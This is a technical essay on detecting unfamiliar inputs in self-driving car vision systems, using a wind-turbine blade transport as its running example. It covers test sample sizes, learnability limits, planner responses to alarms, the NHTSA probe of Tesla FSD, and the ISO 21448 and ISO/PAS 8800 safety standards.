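Both detectors flag half of the strange trucks. But detector 1 catches only 30 of the 120 wrong outputs (25%), while detector 2 catches 100 (83%) and flags fewer trucks that the system got right.

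The test should also record how far away each truck was at the first alarm. If the car is closing in at 10 metres per second, an alarm at 60 metres leaves six seconds to respond, while one at 15 metres leaves one and a half. Testers should measure false alarms per hour separately, on ordinary driving, because a test set with as many strange trucks as ordinary ones doesn't resemble real traffic. They should also report results for each vehicle type, because a detector can have a good average and still miss every vehicle of one type.

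### How many vehicles are enough

Suppose a detector catches every vehicle in a test of n independent vehicles. If its real miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector that misses 1% of vehicles has a 4.95% chance of missing none in a test of 299, and a detector with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance. Zero misses in 299 vehicles therefore supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If the detector misses one vehicle, the same claim requires a test of 473 vehicles, and if it misses two, 628.

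A good detector can easily fail such a test. If the real miss rate is 0.5%, the chance of catching all 299 vehicles is 22%. Engineers should therefore plan for a few misses and choose the number of vehicles in advance. If they keep adding vehicles until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Current detectors miss far more than 1% of vehicles. If a detector misses 72 of 300, or 24%, its true miss rate is probably between 19% and 29%. That estimate is precise enough to reject the detector, but not to choose between two detectors whose miss rates differ by a few percentage points.

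The calculation counts each vehicle once, even if there are 299 frames of it, because frames of the same vehicle are not independent. LostAndFound, a dataset of small road obstacles, has 2,104 images, but Zhao and colleagues note that they come from 13 street scenes with 37 types of obstacle.

The 299 vehicles must also be a random sample of the vehicles the claim covers. At one strange trailer per 100 hours, a fleet that drives 1,000 hours a day would meet 299 in about a month. Five cars that pass the same convoy add only one convoy to the sample. A claim about wrong outputs needs more trucks, because only some of them produce an error. If 40% of outputs are wrong, as in the table, engineers would need about 750 strange trucks to get 299 errors.

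A claim about new types of vehicle is harder to support. If a detector succeeds on all 20 held-out types, the share of types on which it fails could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the engineers picked the 20 at random from all the types the car might meet, but they can only pick from types they have thought of or already recorded.

To support a claim that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours, testers have to run it on about 300 hours of new, representative traffic without a single false alarm.

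### What no test can certify

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper from 2022, ask whether any training method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. They call detection learnable if a method exists for which

average of [R(trained detector) − R(best detector)] ≤ ε(n)

Here R is the expected error, counting both wrong labels on familiar inputs and failures to flag unfamiliar ones. The best detector is the one with the lowest R in a given family, such as all networks of one design. The number of training images is n, and ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must work for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

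Fang and colleagues prove that no method can do this if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap in any way. Suppose, for example, that 10% of ordinary trucks have a long pale shape behind the cab. In one world, every unfamiliar object is a blade transport with exactly the same features as those trucks. In another, every unfamiliar object is a deer. If false alarms and misses count equally, flagging the pale shapes is best in the first world, with an average error of 5% instead of 50%. Accepting them is best in the second, with an error of 0% instead of 5%. The training images are identical in both worlds, so no training method can reliably make the right choice in both, and more images of ordinary trucks don't help.

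Some impossibility results remain even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For fully connected networks, a basic design, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels. Learnability guarantees describe what happens as the training set grows without limit, so they may not help with any realistic training set.

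The theory assumes that the training images are independent, that none of them shows an unfamiliar object, and that unfamiliar objects belong to new classes. A truck with a strange trailer is still a truck, so it doesn't count as unfamiliar under the third assumption, but the example with the pale shapes applies equally to unusual trucks. Outlier training violates the second assumption, so it can improve detection of the kinds of objects it covers.

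Some results are positive under narrower conditions. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both class and style. The blade truck differs in neither, since it is a truck and the same camera filmed it. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, in which, roughly, the amount of training data needed may vary from case to case. An engineer would still not know which case applies to the next strange vehicle.

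These theorems concern training, but testing is also limited: a finite test cannot prove that a detector will catch every novelty. Only a detector that flags everything is certain to do so. Suppose a detector flags all 299 strange trucks in a test. It would still miss a 300th whose features match an ordinary truck's, and the first 299 results cannot rule out that such a truck exists.

Engineers can still make narrower claims. The conformal bound on false alarms holds under the conditions given earlier, because it needs only familiar examples. Testing the detector on a random sample of strange vehicles bounds the miss rate for the population the sample came from. For the blade truck, engineers could defensibly claim with 95% confidence that, on the motorways where the fleet recorded its test, the detector flags at least 99% of the special transports that the vision system outlines wrongly.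 This claim no longer holds once they retrain the vision system, because a new network can compute different features for the same truck.

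## Responding to an alarm on the road

An alarm is useful only if the car responds to it, often within seconds, and a bad response can be worse than none. An alarm for unfamiliar appearance also doesn't indicate whether the vision system has produced output A (a box around the whole truck), B (a box around the cab only) or C (the wrong class), so the car's immediate response has to work for all three.

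### Responses in order of cost

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, the blade truck at 20, and the tip of the blade is 30 metres ahead of the car. (These figures and the others for the truck in this section are illustrative.) With output B, the planner measures 88 metres to the cab. If it is set to keep a two-second gap, or 40 metres at the truck's speed, it does not slow the car, which reaches the blade after six seconds.

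The simplest response is to log the event. This gives annotators a useful recording and lets the fleet warn other cars nearby, though it doesn't help the car that logged it. In Phoenix, such a warning could have gone out before the second Waymo car hit the towed pickup.

The planner can also add margins to the object's assumed size and motion, treating the road behind the cab as occupied until a sensor shows that it is clear and allowing for more paths than the usual prediction does. These margins can't be very wide, though. An object that might accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² could be 1 metre to either side after one second and 4 metres after two, which is more than the width of a lane. If the planner allowed for this much movement by every flagged vehicle, it would soon have no clear path left.

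Keeping more distance has little downside. If the car slows at 1 m/s², it matches the truck's speed after five seconds with 17.5 metres to spare, and can then drop back further. If the alarm was false and the car follows the truck for ten kilometres, it loses 100 seconds.

Another sensor or a slower model may identify the problem, but the car should begin to slow down gently while that check runs. If it holds its speed for three seconds first, it closes 15 metres of a 30-metre gap in that time and another 12.5 metres while slowing down, which leaves 2.5 metres.

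A remote operator takes longer still. In ten seconds at its original speed, the car would gain 50 metres on the truck, but the gap is only 30 metres. An operator can help a car that is already following at a safe distance, for example by confirming that it may overtake, but can't make the first braking decision.

Stopping is the most expensive response, because it can put the car in the path of other traffic.

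| Response | A: whole truck boxed | B: cab only | C: wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Enough | Too late for this car | Too late for this car |
| Widen size and motion | Changes little | Covers the trailer and blade | Allows for a long trailer as well as a bus |
| Keep more distance | Short delay | Avoids the blade if the alarm is early enough | Leaves room for a wrong prediction |
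| Use another sensor or model | Confirms the box | Can find the missing 58 metres | Can correct the class |
| Ask a remote operator | Unnecessary | Too slow for the first decision | Useful before overtaking |
| Stop | Danger without benefit | Only if the car can't avoid the blade otherwise | Rarely justified |

The car can widen its margins and slow gently without first finding out which output it has, because both actions help with outputs B and C and do little harm with A.

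### Avoiding an object without naming it

A car can keep clear of solid matter without knowing what it is. Suppose lidar or radar measures the distance to the nearest part of an object and its speed. To avoid hitting the object if it brakes, the following car needs

gap ≥ v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before its brakes act, a its deceleration, u the object's speed, and b the hardest the object might brake, assumed to be at least a. At 20 metres per second for both, with t = 0.5 seconds and a = 7 m/s², the gap has to be 10 metres if the object can brake as hard as the car. If it could stop dead, as a load that falls off a trailer nearly does, the gap has to be 39 metres. Not knowing what the object is therefore costs about 29 metres of road.

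For output B, the planner should use the nearer of its two measurements, which is the lidar's 30 metres to the blade rather than the camera's 88 metres to the cab. It doesn't need the position of the object's front end while the car stays behind, but the car shouldn't start to overtake a flagged vehicle until it has measured the full length. With a speed advantage of 5 metres per second, the car would pass a 7-metre cab in 1.4 seconds, but it needs 13 seconds to pass the whole combination.

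This approach can fail if the load overhangs the trailer. Software that discards high points can lose the tip of the load, and the tip's height changes as the truck moves. If the tip is 20 metres behind the last axle, a dip in the road that tilts the trailer by 2 degrees moves the tip up or down by 0.7 metres. On a bend where the trailer is at 10 degrees to the lane, the tip is 3.5 metres to the side of the axle, enough to reach the next lane. The planner has to reserve both the space the tip occupies now and the space it will sweep through.

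A smooth or wet surface at a shallow angle can also reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, and the glass fibre in a blade reflects radar much less strongly than steel. A missing return is therefore not evidence of empty space. A pulse that comes back from the road surface shows that its path was clear, but where nothing comes back, the planner should leave that part of the map marked as unknown.

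The measured motion can also be wrong. Radar directly measures only the speed towards or away from the sensor, so an object that moves at 10 metres per second at 80 degrees to the line of sight appears to move at 1.7. Lidar has trouble measuring the motion of long, uniform surfaces. If both ends of a blade are out of view, successive scans look almost the same however fast the blade moves along its length. The formula then gives the wrong gap even though the measured distance is right. To be safe, a following car should assume the lowest speed that fits the measurements until tracking settles the speed.

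### Planning when the networks disagree

The *Fail2Drive* tests showed that good detection doesn't guarantee a good response. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) address this with robust imitative planning (RIP), which uses the same uncertainty estimate to raise an alarm and to choose a path.

RIP trains several networks on recordings of expert driving. For a scene x, network k gives each possible path y a likelihood q_k(y | x), which is high if an expert would probably drive that path. The variance of log q_k across the networks shows how much they disagree. The cautious version of RIP rates each path by its lowest score from any network, then picks the path with the best rating:

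y* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

A further term can favour paths that end near the destination. A less cautious version uses the average score instead of the lowest.

Here are illustrative scores for two ways to drive behind the blade truck:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close up to the cab | −1 | −1 | −7 | −3 | −7 | 8 |
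| Hold the distance | −3 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −5 | 0.7 |

Using network 1 alone would send the car into the blade, and so would averaging the networks' scores. The cautious version of RIP holds the distance because network 3 gives moving closer a very low probability. The networks' scores for holding the distance are similar, so the car has a safe path and may not need an alarm. But like any ensemble, RIP fails if all its networks miss the trailer.

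Filos and colleagues tested RIP in the CARLA simulator. They trained it in one town and tested it on road layouts that town didn't have, running ten trials for each route. The table shows the share of trips that reached the destination without an infraction. DIM is an earlier planner that uses a single network.

| New layout | DIM | RIP, average | RIP, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
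| Hills | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

The standard errors are between 6 and 14 percentage points, so the advantage on unusual turns could be due to chance. The improvement on roundabouts is clearer, but even the cautious version failed on more than half of those trips. On recordings of real driving in Boston, the cautious version's predicted paths were on average 3.29 metres from the true ones, compared with 3.64 metres for DIM. The team couldn't guarantee that those scenes were new to the networks.

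The team tested RIP as an alarm by collecting 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method and checking the uncertainty four seconds before impact. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but DIM's likelihood was not. A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s covers 100 metres in four seconds, and can stop in about 45 metres by braking hard at 7 m/s².

When RIP can't find a good path, a variant called AdaRIP prompts a human driver to take over and learns from what the driver does. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. But in the experiments, CARLA's autopilot stood in for the human, so help was always immediate and competent. Filos and colleagues also warn that AdaRIP needs many examples and can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. All of these tests used unusual roads, so they provide little evidence about how well the method handles a strange vehicle.

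### Keeping options open for a slower model

A language model may reason better about a strange scene than a fast monitor, but the car keeps moving while the model works. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combine the two in a system called AESOP:

1. An object detector describes the camera image in words, and a small language model converts the description into a list of numbers, its embedding.
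2. The system compares the embedding with stored embeddings from ordinary operation. It raises an alarm if even the closest ones are too different, with the threshold set so that 95% of the ordinary scenes pass.
3. After an alarm, the planner follows a short stretch of path from which the available fallbacks all remain within reach. This usually means slowing down.
4. Meanwhile, a large language model decides whether to carry on or which fallback to use.

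The car behind the blade truck could fall back to following at a longer distance or stopping on the hard shoulder. It may not be able to do either in time if the alarm comes halfway through an overtake. AESOP's planner must keep at least one fallback available even before an alarm, so it could not begin an overtake that removed both.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle reaches the chosen fallback within a fixed time if a feasible plan exists at the start, the vehicle moves as its model predicts, and the language model answers by its deadline. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model chooses well.

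One test compared AESOP with two other planners on 500 simulated flights of a delivery drone, with a deadline of 1.5 seconds for the answer. A planner that searched for a fallback only after detecting the danger reached the chosen landing area in 15% of flights. One that planned fallbacks in advance but didn't account for the delay reached it in 23%. AESOP reached it in all of them. The delay was the same for all three planners, so most of the benefit came from reserving time for the answer.

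The assumed 1.5 seconds was optimistic. When the team timed the components for a real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to give a step-by-step answer, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A car moving at 25 metres per second travels 78 metres in 3.1 seconds and 472 metres in 18.9 seconds. Newer models may answer faster, but a mobile connection can add delays. The detector and the small embedding model ran on the drone's computer and together took about 0.05 seconds, in which the car would travel 1.3 metres.

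The language model also made mistakes in a text-only test about an air taxi. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without reasoning, it did so in 65% and 6%. If the model misses about one dangerous anomaly in nine, the car shouldn't return to its normal gap based on the model's answer alone. For output B, the planner should also wait until the lidar points fit inside the corrected box.

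Sinha and colleagues tested the fast monitor on the CARLA scenes that Elhafsi's team had built. With the embedding model Mistral, it caught 95% of anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate, but it was given perfect lists of the objects in each scene. A version that used CLIP to take features directly from the image caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate. Both tests used stored images of ordinary scenes from the same routes as the anomalies. When the stored images came only from other routes, CLIP's false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because small visual differences on a new road looked like anomalies. A monitor with that many false alarms would be unusable on unfamiliar roads if each alarm made the car brake. The false alarms would do much less harm if they only stopped the car from overtaking, although the car would still be slow.

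### When stopping is the danger

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops, though engineers sometimes treat it as the safe default. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases that the news site Electrek matched to Tesla's reports to regulators. On 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 stopped at night in the centre lane of a Florida freeway. A semitrailer truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, killing the driver. On 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a Ford pickup hit it from behind, killing its driver as well. In both cases, the reports list a driver-assistance system as verified to be engaged and the car's speed as 0 mph.

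Tesla redacted the accounts of what happened and the software versions, so the public doesn't know why the cars stopped. The cause could have been a false detection, a driver pressing the brake, or a system stopping because the driver had become unresponsive. The crashes are evidence that standing still in a live lane is dangerous, but not that a detector made an error. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly engaged, and redactions again limit what outsiders can learn about the cause.

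A false alarm that makes a car slow down delays it by a minute or two, but one that makes it stop in its lane can kill someone. A truck behind it travelling at 25 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s². At night, the driver may see the car's lights from much farther away without realising that it isn't moving.

The car therefore needs much stronger evidence to stop than to leave a wider gap. Stopping in the lane is right when the car would otherwise hit something, as at Williston, where the trailer blocked the road. In most other cases, the car should slow down, warn the traffic behind and look for a hard shoulder or an exit.

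### How a regulator examines self-monitoring

A car that relies on alarms must also detect when its sensors no longer have a clear view. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, includes software meant to detect this and warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of that software, covering about 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, EA26002, 2026).

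The analysis follows a preliminary evaluation that began in October 2024 and concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. The company concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

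Glare is a change in viewing conditions, so detecting it is a different task from detecting a strange trailer. But NHTSA's questions about Tesla's glare-detection software would also suit a trailer detector. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the software's thresholds, the counts of correct and false detections, and the conditions that the software cannot recognise. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking, and whether those changes caused more missed detections.

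In several of its questions, NHTSA asks for the intervals between an obstruction coming into view, the software recognising it, the alert and the handover to the driver. A benchmark score such as AUROC measures none of these intervals. Suppose recognition takes two seconds, the alert another second and the driver's reaction two more. At 25 metres per second, the car travels 125 metres before the driver brakes and about 45 more before it stops, so it cannot stop in time for an obstacle 150 metres away, even if the software detects it correctly.

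According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks what testing supported these changes. A less intrusive alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to miss a real one.

FSD uses only cameras, so it can't check an object's position against lidar or radar. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

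Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an engineering analysis means that NHTSA has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem, but it can still end without a finding of a defect. It can also lead to a recall. Outside engineers can check little of the evidence so far because nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

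### What standards and safety cases require

NHTSA usually investigates after crashes, while international standards are meant to make manufacturers look for such problems before release. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities fall short. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. It requires developers to reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring for new ones after release. Output B is an unknown hazard until someone thinks of blade transports or the fleet records one, and the manufacturer then has to reduce the risk.

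ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies a similar approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that the system is safe enough. Neither document sets a pass mark for an OOD detector, so the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it.

The manufacturer can make that defence in a safety case, a structured argument backed by documented evidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* places OOD detection in the safety case from the specification stage onwards. Engineers should derive the detector's requirements from the hazards and state them as numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. They should also decide in advance what each alarm triggers, such as human intervention or a fallback manoeuvre, because the response affects the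 design of the whole vehicle.

The review distinguishes filters, which use the vision model's own features, from wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. A filter needs less computation than a wrapper, but it can't detect anything that the model's features leave out. A wrapper can provide a more independent check.

For blade transports, a safety case would have to show how often the vision system gets the outline or class wrong, how often the detector catches these errors in time, how often the response then works, and how much harm false alarms cause. Suppose the vision system is wrong for 40% of blade transports, the detector catches 83% of those errors in time, and the response then works 95% of the time. Errors would remain uncorrected for about 8.5% of blade transports. If a lidar check independently corrected 90% of those, about 0.85% would remain. But the two checks may fail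 together, for example on a thin blade tip that covers few pixels and reflects few lidar pulses, so engineers have to measure the combined rate on real trucks instead of multiplying the separate rates.

The safety case also has to stay valid after release. The same review calls for the system to log any evidence that it no longer meets its requirements. If blade transports are ten times as common as the manufacturer assumed, or the detector misses more of them than it did in testing, the logs should contain evidence of this, and the manufacturer has to revise the safety case or restrict where the cars drive.
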